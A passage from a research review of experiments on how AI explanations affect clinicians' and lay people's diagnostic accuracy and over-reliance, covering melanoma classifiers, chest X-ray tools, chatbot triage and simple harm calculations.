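The group tested it on 116 clinicians, who diagnosed the lesions alone, then with the system's label, then with the label and its reasons. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they got right) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% to 73.2%. The label clearly helped, but the reasons added 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. With the reasons, 52 clinicians did better and 34 did worse.

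When the system gave reasons with its label, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was 12.25% higher than with the label alone, and their trust in the system's decisions was 17.52% higher. They also agreed with the system a little more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%.

When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time if they saw only its label and 67.9% if they also saw its reasons. The difference could plausibly range from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the experiment doesn't establish that good reasons make clinicians more likely to accept wrong labels. But if the reasons had substantially helped clinicians catch errors, agreement with wrong labels should have fallen, and there is no sign that it did.

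The same group got a better result a year later. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 lesions each, half of them melanomas, while tracking their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's label alone and 82.7% when they saw the same lesions again with the AI's reasons. This time the increase was statistically significant. Individual results still varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

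Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference:

- The earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for every lesion, while the later ones only had to diagnose.
- The later classifier was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% instead of 81%.
- The earlier system displayed every feature it had predicted, including the doubtful ones. The later system displayed only the one it was most confident about, which was more likely to be correct and quicker to read.

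All of these are plausible, and the last would be useful to designers if it held up. But by a rough calculation from the reported P values, the difference between the two gains (0.9 and 2.8 points) could be due to chance, so both could be estimates of the same small benefit.

The order of the rounds is a bigger problem. In both experiments, everyone saw the label alone first and the reasons later, on the same lesions, so some of the gain could come from practice or from paying more attention the second time. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the studies they cite are about radiology. Giving half the dermatologists the reasons first would have settled the question.

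The later system is also less faithful by design in one respect, because its diagnosis no longer follows automatically from the features it displays. Its network has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that it could use photographs nobody had annotated. Dermatologists did better with this system than with the earlier, stricter one. This suggests that the improvement didn't come from faithfulness, though too much else changed to show that faithfulness is harmful.

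The eye tracking gives some support to the idea that experts check what the system tells them. In the round where the system gave reasons, dermatologists fixed their gaze an average of 22.7 times on lesions where they ended up disagreeing with it and 16.7 times where they agreed. They evidently worked harder on the disagreements, but this may be because those lesions were difficult, and the same pattern appeared when they saw only the label. Extra scrutiny of disagreements also doesn't prevent the dangerous error, which is accepting a wrong label after a brief look.

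The clearest improvement was among radiologists. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Some used an AI system that gave explanations, and others used one that didn't. Each radiologist used only one system, so none benefited from seeing the X-rays a second time. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without.

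Both groups of radiologists detected disease at the same average rate, 90.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on diseased and healthy images, so the whole gain must have come from the healthy ones. This implies that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy images without explanations and 77% with them. That is a worthwhile reduction in needless scans and worry, but the explanations didn't help radiologists find lesions they would otherwise have missed.

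### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, came closest to isolating what makes an explanation misleading. They gave 80 cases each to 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, and the participant had to say whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestion came alone in a quarter of the cases and with a heat map, a written explanation, or both in the rest.

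The researchers chose the cases so that the system was right 70% of the time. They paid the top-scoring 20% of participants double, which gave people a reason to stay alert. A specialised model trained on hospital radiology reports wrote each explanation to fit the label the system had already chosen.

Written explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map to the text reduced this over-reliance, and the combination was the most useful of the options. It is unclear why the map helped, but it may have shown readers where to look, so that they compared the text with the X-ray instead of just accepting it.

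The more original part of the experiment concerns the quality of the explanations. Three experienced radiologists scored every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained, whether or not the suggested finding was right. This allowed Kayser and colleagues to distinguish four situations, and they illustrate each with a case:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
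|---|---|---|
| **Finding wrong** | The system suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helps clinicians see the mistake | The system suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the good explanation persuades clinicians to agree |
| **Finding right** | The system correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but the poor explanation puts clinicians off | The system correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation raises accuracy, especially if it is written |

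Clinicians do check reasons against the image, which is a premise of the argument for designing explanations for them. When a reason didn't fit the X-ray, they counted it against the diagnosis. But a reason can fit the X-ray without justifying the diagnosis. Hazy shadowing in both lungs may really be there, for example, but it is compatible with bleeding, infection or fluid. Similarly, the mole in Xu and colleagues' paper was lopsided but harmless.

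Current language models write explanations that describe images far more fluently than the model in this experiment did, and probably more accurately. Better descriptions help when the diagnosis is right. When it is wrong, a more accurate description moves the case from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one, where the clinician has no warning of the error. To prevent this, the explanations would have to become better at reporting evidence against the diagnosis, not just more accurate about the evidence for it.

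The left-hand column may seem to contradict Jabbour and colleagues' finding that clinicians ignored heat maps that were plainly off target. The type of explanation could account for this. A doctor can check and reject a claim such as "There is shadowing at the base of the left lung", but a heat map that highlights a bone contains no claim to check. The participants in *Fool Me Once?* also rated how useful each explanation had been in judging the AI's suggestion, so they had to think about it.

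Another experiment, run in 2022 with 220 US physicians, compared two kinds of visual explanation. The physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly supported the advice. The other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray, a method close to similar-case retrieval.

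When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown boxes reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, and those shown example images 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the study randomized which X-rays came with wrong advice, the drop in accuracy was caused by the advice and not by harder cases.

Physicians with boxes also accepted the advice sooner, whether or not it was correct. The boxes seem to have worked partly by saving them the effort of checking. This helps when the system is right, and on these figures boxes would give better overall accuracy than example images even if the system were wrong half the time. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that either kind of explanation is better than none.

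### Why trust is a poor measure

Ratings of trust are common because they are much easier to collect than counts of caught errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, looked at seven studies in medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Some of these results are only opinions. In one study, about 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and in another, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust results they found understandable.

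Clinicians may trust an AI system's decision even when it is wrong. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, they gave the system's decisions an average trust score of 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with the label and 4.8 when they disagreed. This is reasonable for someone with no other information, but it means the score largely measures agreement.

In the final round, the system also displayed how certain it was of each output. The researchers had adjusted the displayed certainty to match the system's real reliability. Clinicians in the interviews described earlier had asked for this information, but those in the study trusted uncertain and confident outputs almost equally (6.96 and 6.95). Their confidence in their own diagnoses moved in the right direction, from 7.82 to 7.69, but the change was too small to matter in practice.

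Clinicians can trust a tool less than a simpler one even when it improves their decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that, despite the gain in accuracy, clinicians gave the AI system an average trust rating of 4.62 when it listed how much each feature contributed and 4.65 when it displayed its performance figures. They gave 4.95 to the Centor score, a simple points rule for diagnosing strep throat, so anyone measuring only trust would have recommended the Centor score. This comparison is with a different tool, not with the same AI system unexplained, so it doesn't show that explanations reduce trust.

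Interviews about cancer staging, or working out how far a tumour has spread, suggest how this can happen. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compares three displays. The one that followed clinical reasoning most closely won the most trust. The second marked individual lesions, so readers could verify each one and find errors there, but it didn't help them judge the logic of the staging. Readers mostly disliked the third, which was abstract and hard to interpret. When it revealed errors in the system's overall decision-making, they also lost confidence in the system, as a good explanation should make them do.

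Clinicians can't reliably report whether an explanation affected their decisions, so one they praise in a survey may have had no effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The doctors sometimes saw a suggested dose from an AI system, with or without a simple list of the features behind it. The suggestion strongly influenced what they prescribed. Adding the explanation didn't increase that influence, and the doctors who called the explanation useful were no more likely to have been swayed by it.

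All these participants used the system for about an hour. Trust can change with longer use, and *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research showing that it drops quickly once an automated system makes errors and is difficult to restore. A doctor whom the system has misled might read its next explanation more sceptically than any volunteer would. But she can learn only from the errors she hears about, and a melanoma that she and the system both called harmless may be found months later at another clinic.

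### Specialists, generalists and trainees

The argument for designing explanations for clinicians is strongest for people who could do the task unaided, and the experiments partly support this. The radiologists who searched for lung lesions raised fewer false alarms when they had explanations. In the experiment with boxes and example images, 132 of the 220 physicians were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The radiologists' ratings of the advice's usefulness depended more on whether it was correct than the other physicians' ratings did. The radiologists were apparently better at recognizing bad advice, but the ratings don't show that they acted on it.

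Expertise also changed which explanations helped. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-specialists more than example images did only if the system expressed high confidence, and helped radiologists more only if it expressed low confidence. The researchers assigned the confidence figures at random, so this can't be because uncertain advice came with harder X-rays. One guess is that a low figure prompts radiologists to inspect the box properly, while non-specialists who can't judge the box rely on the figure. The interaction was barely statistically significant.

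Kayser and colleagues summarise Gaube and colleagues' *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) as finding that visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who weren't specialists in the task. People often cite the study as evidence that generalists need explanations most. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that persuaded physicians to follow it would have raised their scores. The study is good evidence about $a_{\text{right}}$ for generalists, but it didn't test $a_{\text{wrong}}$.

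The best evidence on generalists is still the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which heat maps did little to protect them from a biased model. The mole experiment by Xu and colleagues also provides evidence on generalists, because it tested primary care physicians as well as lay people.

Trainees are over-represented in these experiments, but how they differ from senior doctors is under-studied. Of the 220 physicians in the American X-ray experiment, 166 were residents, meaning doctors still in specialist training. *Fool Me Once?* deliberately included both students and qualified doctors, because Kayser and colleagues wanted people who knew enough not to depend entirely on the system but would still pay attention to it. Much of the evidence about "physicians" therefore comes from people early in their careers, which makes it a doubtful guide to senior specialists. It also doesn't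 show whether trainees are easier to mislead, since that requires comparing the two groups on the same wrong outputs. Nagendran and colleagues examined clinical experience and found no link with how doctors used the AI's suggestions.

The two melanoma experiments measured experience differently, so their results on it don't necessarily conflict. Chanda and colleagues counted years as a dermatologist and found no connection with how much the reasons helped. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians reported how often they used a dermatoscope and whether they took part in scientific discussions about it. Those who were more involved tended to gain more from the reasons, although the correlation was weak (0.2, where 1 is perfect). Familiarity with the vocabulary may matter more than seniority, since a dermatologist can practise for twenty years without describing a mole in terms of "polymorphous vessels"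 or "pseudopods".

Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope had the highest accuracy of any group in that experiment when they saw only the classifier's label, perhaps because they were content to follow a classifier that was better than they were. When the system added its reasons, their accuracy fell more than any other group's. A family doctor who looks at a few moles a month is more like these clinicians than like the specialists who helped write the list of features.

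## What explanations do to lay people's decisions

People checking their own moles usually know less about moles than even clinicians who rarely use a dermatoscope. The mole experiment by Xu and colleagues directly tested how explanations affect these people, because it separated the cases in which the classifier was wrong. It is also the main source for the claim that explanations mislead the public but not doctors.

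According to Columbia DBMI, the journal version, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, found that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The December 2025 preprint gives the same two results to one decimal place, and the more detailed numbers below come from it.

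### Different tasks for lay people and doctors

The 623 lay participants came from Facebook groups and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read a short tutorial on the ABCDE warning signs and answered practice questions. Each then judged whether each of twelve photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs in the pool were of melanomas, and half showed darker skin.

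The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at twelve photographs of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, with autocomplete from a list of 445 diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare skin lymphoma. Xu and colleagues chose these four because doctors had previously diagnosed them less accurately on darker skin. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

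| | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two labels | Name up to three diseases |
| Expected score from guessing | 50% | Close to zero |
| Share of AI suggestions that were right | 83.3% | About 79% |
| Average score without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% (first answer), 16.1% (any of three) |

Participants were randomly assigned to one of the four displays and one of two orders. Some judged each photograph alone and then again with the AI. The others judged it with the AI first and then reconsidered after the AI was removed from the screen.

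### Written explanations and lay people

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table breaks this down by display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All twelve photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

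Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. None of the explanations helped people spot mistakes, since none has a smaller loss in the "AI wrong" column than the bare prediction. Written explanations had the best overall result only because the AI was right on ten of the twelve photographs. With a less accurate classifier, their gain would shrink and eventually become a loss.

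People lost 14.6 points when they saw a wrong label with only a confidence score, about two thirds of the loss with written explanations. Removing the explanations from a phone app would therefore leave most of the harm.

There is modest evidence that written explanations made things worse. The gap between accuracy changes on right and wrong labels was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 with the prediction alone. That 11.3-point difference is statistically significant, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 22 points. Neither the larger gain on right labels nor the larger loss on wrong ones is significant on its own. The small differences between heat maps, similar cases and the prediction alone could easily be due to chance.

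Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to explain each label "to a lay person" in short bullet points that followed the ABCDE signs, listing only the signs it was certain of and nothing else. These explanations were therefore designed for lay people in the sense this debate is about. They used terms that participants had learned from the tutorial a few minutes earlier, which probably made them easy to follow and hard to doubt. None of the four displays told people how many melanomas the classifier misses or when to see a doctor regardless of the result, so the experiment is not evidence against giving lay users that information.

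The quality of the explanations affected lay people less than it should have. When the AI was right but the three dermatologists had graded the explanation as poor, written explanations improved people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did, and by about 9 points more than showing similar cases did. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the journal version, Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

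But when the AI was wrong and the dermatologists had rated the explanation highly, people's scores fell 12 points more with written explanations than with heat maps. Kayser and colleagues found much the same among clinicians reading chest X-rays. Both of the mole experiment's results on explanation quality come from small subsets of the data, and Xu and colleagues made many such comparisons, so a few of the results could be due to chance.

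Written explanations also weakened the link between users' confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. This matters at home, where a user who feels unsure may still call a doctor.

### Fewer false alarms, but no more melanomas found

Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is well within chance. Perhaps the tutorial had already made people suspicious of most melanomas. Xu and colleagues hope that AI will improve early detection and reduce unnecessary visits, but their results for lay people support only the hope of fewer unnecessary visits.

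Half the photographs were melanomas, surely a far higher share than among the moles people photograph at home. Because so many of those are harmless, fewer false alarms would save a lot of appointments. But the 21.1-point loss combines two kinds of error. Wrongly accepting "melanoma" leads to a frightening week and an unnecessary appointment, while a person who wrongly accepts "harmless" may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread. An app's safety depends mainly on the second error, so a trial should report it separately.

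Lay people also ignored good advice. Even with help, they scored well below the 83.3% they would have got by copying every label. An even more persuasive explanation would have looked better if judged only on overall accuracy.

Xu and colleagues recommend that tools for the public show uncertainty for each case and present their output as preliminary until a professional confirms it. Both ideas seem sensible, but the experiment tested neither beyond showing a confidence score. They also suggest similar cases as a safer choice than written explanations, because comparing pictures takes active effort. Their results give this little support, since people lost 17.0 points with similar cases when the AI was wrong, slightly more than with heat maps or the prediction alone. Every similar case had the label the AI had predicted, so even careful comparison couldn't have revealed that harmless moles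 can look the same.

The gap in lay people's accuracy between lighter and darker skin narrowed from 3.2 to 1.7 points when they had the AI's help. Xu and colleagues had trained the classifier to perform similarly on both. The narrowing is encouraging but not statistically significant, and it comes from the AI's predictions rather than from any explanation.

### Were the physicians resilient?

Zewe reports that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance" and did best when shown only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. The preprint supports both claims less firmly than the news coverage suggests. If both are true, they are a good reason to design differently for clinicians and patients.

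When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. But it could not have fallen much, because without help they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. If the wrongly labelled cases were about as hard as the rest, physicians who replaced every correct answer with the AI's wrong one would have lost at most 11.5 percentage points, while lay people could have lost nearly 70.

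Accuracy also misses most of the ways a physician could follow bad advice. Suppose she thinks a rash is ringworm, the AI suggests eczema, and it is really Lyme disease. If she changes her answer to eczema, the AI has misled her, but her score stays at zero. Counting how often physicians wrote down the AI's wrong diagnosis would test this directly, but Xu and colleagues analyse changes in accuracy instead.

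The answer form also gave physicians some protection. It had three boxes, so they could keep their own diagnosis first and enter the AI's suggestion second or third. Lay people couldn't hedge this way because they had to choose between "melanoma" and "harmless".

Physicians resisted correct suggestions as well. With the AI's help, about 33% of their first answers were right, and about 60% of their lists contained the right disease. The AI's suggestion was right about 79% of the time, so they would have done far better by giving it as their first answer. Someone who is sceptical of every suggestion will resist the AI's errors without necessarily recognising them.

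The physicians' scepticism would have been more justified outside the experiment. The classifier's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 47.8%, but the researchers selected photographs so that it would be right much more often in the experiment.

### Did physicians do best without explanations?

On first answers, the bare prediction did give physicians the largest gain. The gains below are in percentage points.

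| Display | First answer right | Right disease among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar cases | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Heat maps rank first if all three answers are counted. On first answers alone, the bare prediction led written explanations by 8.1 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 points in favor of the bare prediction to 4 points in favor of written explanations. The groups were small, averaging 19 physicians each, because the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order.

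The groups' starting scores also differed. After the preprint's statistical adjustments, physicians who would later see written explanations started about 7 points ahead of those who would see only the prediction, but with the AI's help they finished about 1 point behind. The group shown similar cases finished 2.5 points ahead of the prediction-only group. The prediction-only group's larger gain therefore seems mostly to reflect its lower starting score, and the final scores give no good reason to prefer one display to another.

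It is fair to conclude that explanations did not noticeably improve physicians' diagnoses, which fits the small and uncertain gains in most of the experiments on clinicians. Saying that physicians are better off without explanations goes too far.

One result favours written explanations for physicians. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 is perfect). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. A primary care physician who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient, so this closer link between confidence and accuracy could matter more than a few points of accuracy. However, the result comes from a small group and needs repeating.

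The physicians were also fairly junior, averaging six years' experience. The statistical tables include an "under 18" age group among them, so at least one participant must have given wrong details.

### What the medical students add

Lay people and physicians had done tasks of different difficulty, so Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to medical students. Students and physicians then saw the same photographs and answer boxes, so these can't be the reason if students rely on the AI more than physicians do.

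A participant counted as "deferential" if the AI was also correct on every case the participant got right. Deference was 6.7 percentage points more common among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points less common among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences are statistically significant.

The trouble is that this definition also fits people who simply don't know the answer. Imagine a physician who never looks at the AI and names the right disease 11.5% of the time. If she gets two cases on which the AI is wrong, the chance that she misses both is

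$$(1-0.115)^2\approx 0.78$$

So she would usually count as deferential despite ignoring the AI, as long as she got something right elsewhere. If students also ignored the AI and were right 8% of the time (an invented figure), they would miss both cases about 85% of the time. That gap of roughly 6 points is almost as large as the real one, and it comes entirely from knowing less dermatology. The preprint's comparison adjusts for age, experience and several other traits, but not for people's accuracy without AI.

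The same problem also affects the experiment's finding that deferential people scored lower to begin with. Among lay people, they started at 65.8% and the others at 72.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who need help most are the easiest to mislead. They may well be right, but people who know less are also more likely to miss both of the AI's mistakes without its influence.

Xu and colleagues also report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and that written explanations misled students more easily. This is better evidence that training helps, and it answers the objection about different tasks. But even the students had some medical training, so they are far from being lay people. The low starting point also still makes the physicians' resilience hard to measure.

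The preprint does not show resilience rising steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI describes it as rising directly. Participants with 10 to 20 years' experience deferred clearly less often than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years deferred about as often as the least experienced group. Scores on three short logic puzzles predicted deference better than experience did. One puzzle asks how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. People who scored higher deferred less often, perhaps because they habitually check answers that look obvious.

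### Seeing the AI first

Some clinicians prefer to examine a patient before looking at the AI's output, and Xu and colleagues recommend this order. In their experiment, deference to the AI was on average 8.4 points more common among lay people who saw its output first, and 19 points more common among physicians who saw it first and had written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents the physicians' result as the weak point in their resilience.

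Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant, and the definition of deference has the flaw just described. Final accuracy was practically the same in both orders. Among lay people who saw the AI first, accuracy hardly changed after the AI disappeared, which suggests that they kept their first impression.

Judging a mole before seeing the AI's label helps lay users less than clinicians, because lay users' own opinions are often wrong. Answering a few questions about the mole first might still make them look at it properly. Xu and colleagues' examples suggest that this could sometimes help. People tended to beat the AI when a photograph contained something unusual, and the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle.

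The lay participants were not looking at their own moles and had no doctor to ask. A person at home has to decide whether to see a doctor, which is a slightly different question from whether a mole is melanoma or harmless. These results therefore apply to lay users, not to patients in a doctor's care.

### Chatbots and the decision to get help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues directly tested how people decide whether to seek help. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about falling ill, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and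 four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
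|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The two did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. Across all groups, people chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

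The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study made no measurable difference to people's choice of action, which matters more to someone with a sudden headache than naming the condition. The conclusion on their project page, that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment", is therefore right only about naming conditions.

Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those, whereas a doctor would have asked about the missing details. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and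 the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss occurred because many users left a relevant condition out of their final answer even after it had appeared on the screen. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that users finally listed. Users therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One user justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

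In both this experiment and the mole experiment, people had trouble telling good output from bad. The mole classifier gave one label for a photograph, which users could only accept or reject, so this difficulty led them to follow the AI too readily when the label was wrong. Chatbot users had to supply the facts and then choose from several suggestions, some right and some wrong, so the same difficulty led them to overlook the right answer. A few chatbot users did better. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions.

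Bean and colleagues didn't compare answers with and without reasons, so their experiment can't show what the explanations contributed. It does show that plain language isn't enough. The chatbots wrote in ordinary prose and, unlike heat maps or leaflets, could answer follow-up questions, but people still missed the relevant condition most of the time. Explanations for lay users probably need to include questions about missing facts and put the recommended action first, instead of listing possibilities for the reader to sort out.

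The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The chatbots also date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger models. These would probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A newer chatbot that asked good questions could reduce the first loss without doing much about the second.

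Two ways of testing without real users would have missed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Language models playing the patients also did clearly better than the real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. Their scores barely predicted which scenarios real users would find difficult. Ankolekar proposes judging an explanation by whether patients can answer questions about it afterwards. This test requires real patients, because simulated ones would probably make the explanation look clearer than it is.

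## How the choice of reader affects safety, and whether one tool can serve both

The reader of an AI output is often the last person who can stop a mistake from harming someone. A system's accuracy is therefore only one of the things that decide how much harm it does:

$$\text{expected harm per output}=(1-p)\times f\times c$$

Here $p$ is the share of outputs that are right, $f$ is the share of wrong outputs that the reader follows, and $c$ is the average harm from following one. Halving $f$ prevents as much harm as halving the error rate. The choice of reader changes $f$, because some readers are better able to spot a wrong label. It also changes $c$, because a wrong label does much less harm if somebody else examines the mole afterwards.

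The formula covers only harm. A reader who ignores every output has an $f$ of zero but gets no benefit from the system, so a fair comparison also has to count correct outputs.

### When a written explanation is worth its risk

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a written explanation added 4.8 percentage points to what lay people gained from a right label (13.4 instead of 8.6) and 6.5 points to what they lost from a wrong one (21.1 instead of 14.6). For a classifier with accuracy $p$, adding the explanation raises average accuracy if

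$$4.8p>6.5(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{6.5}{4.8+6.5}\approx 57.5\%$$

The classifier was right on 83.3% of the photographs, well above this break-even point. Written explanations did 2.9 points better than the prediction alone.

That calculation treats misleading one person as being as bad as helping one person is good. If misleading someone is instead $k$ times as bad, then at 83.3% accuracy the explanation is no better than the prediction alone once $k$ exceeds about 3.7.

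A developer can also decide not to offer the classifier to the public at all, and the same arithmetic works for that choice.

| Comparison | AI accuracy needed if $k=1$ | Highest tolerable $k$ at 83.3% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation against bare prediction | 57.5% | 3.7 |
| Written explanation against no AI | 61.2% | 3.2 |
| Bare prediction against no AI | 62.9% | 2.9 |

On these figures, the bare prediction is never the best of the three options, whatever the accuracy or the value of $k$. At the experiment's accuracy, lay people do best with the explained version if $k$ is below 3.2 and with no AI if it is higher. So if an app is too dangerous with explanations, removing them would not make it safe.

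This ranking is fragile, because neither the 4.8 nor the 6.5 is statistically significant by itself. The data are also compatible with an explanation that adds 2 points to the gain and 9 to the loss. The break-even accuracy would then be 82%, almost exactly the classifier's accuracy, and the bare prediction would be the best option for any $k$ between about 1.1 and 2.9.

The calculation also assumes that people's reactions to right and wrong labels don't depend on how accurate the classifier is, but they probably do. Users who kept seeing obvious mistakes would start to doubt the labels, while users of a nearly perfect classifier might stop looking at their moles. Participants saw only twelve photographs, which gave them little chance to do either. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which an assistant that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap in physicians' accuracy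 between lighter and darker skin, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it. A less accurate system may therefore harm patients with some skin tones more than others, which an average would not show.

Accuracy can also differ greatly between the two labels. Half the photographs in the experiment showed melanomas, but suppose that only one in 200 of the moles people photograph at home is a melanoma (an invented figure). Suppose also that the classifier correctly labels 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless moles, in line with its balanced accuracy in testing. Out of 10,000 moles, it would label about 1,535 as melanoma, of which only about 43 would be melanomas. It would label about 8,465 as harmless, of which seven or eight would be melanomas.

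Overall accuracy is still 85%, but a "melanoma" label is now right less than 3% of the time and a "harmless" label more than 99.9% of the time. If the tool gave reasons in support of every label, some 1,500 people would be given reasons to believe they had cancer when they didn't. It would be better to show a note beside the "melanoma" label saying that most flagged moles are harmless but a doctor should look at this one anyway. The seven or eight people with a missed melanoma are harder to help, because it would seem unreasonable to distrust a label that is nearly always right.

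The size of $k$ depends on which mistake the reader makes. Most people would surely say that a missed melanoma is far more than 3.7 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. But lay people were about as accurate on melanomas with the AI as without it. Its correct labels seem to have helped them catch roughly as many melanomas as its wrong labels made them miss. Someone who cares only about missed cancers would therefore find little in the experiment for or against the app. Xu and colleagues don't break the melanoma results down by type of explanation, so we can't tell whether written explanations made that balance better or worse.

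### Who can still catch a missed melanoma

A false "melanoma" usually leads to another examination. A false "harmless" gets a second look only if somebody decides to look despite the label.

| Setting | Who can correct a false "melanoma" | Who can correct a false "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Dermatology clinic | The dermatologist, then the laboratory after a biopsy | The dermatologist, if she examines the mole herself |
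| (b) Primary care | The physician, then the dermatologist he refers the patient to | The physician, if he looks before accepting the label |
| (c) At home | Any doctor the user visits | Only the user, unless the mole later worries her enough to see a doctor |

In setting (b), safety depends heavily on whether the physician's judgment is independent of the classifier's. Suppose the classifier misses 15% of melanomas and the physician, working alone, misses 40% (again, invented numbers). If he accepts the classifier's labels, 15% of melanomas are missed. If he refers every patient whose mole he or the classifier flags, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% are missed. Although he is much worse than the classifier at detecting melanomas, he can still catch more than half of those it misses.

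The classifier and the physician probably share some mistakes, since some melanomas look harmless to everyone. A convincing explanation could add to these by persuading the physician to accept the classifier's errors. Referring every patient whose mole either of them finds suspicious also leads to many unnecessary referrals. If the classifier wrongly flags 15% of harmless moles and the physician wrongly suspects 30%, about 40% of patients with harmless moles will be referred. A clinic with a long waiting list would be tempted to skip the referral whenever the classifier labels a mole harmless, even if the physician is suspicious, and that would remove the safeguard.

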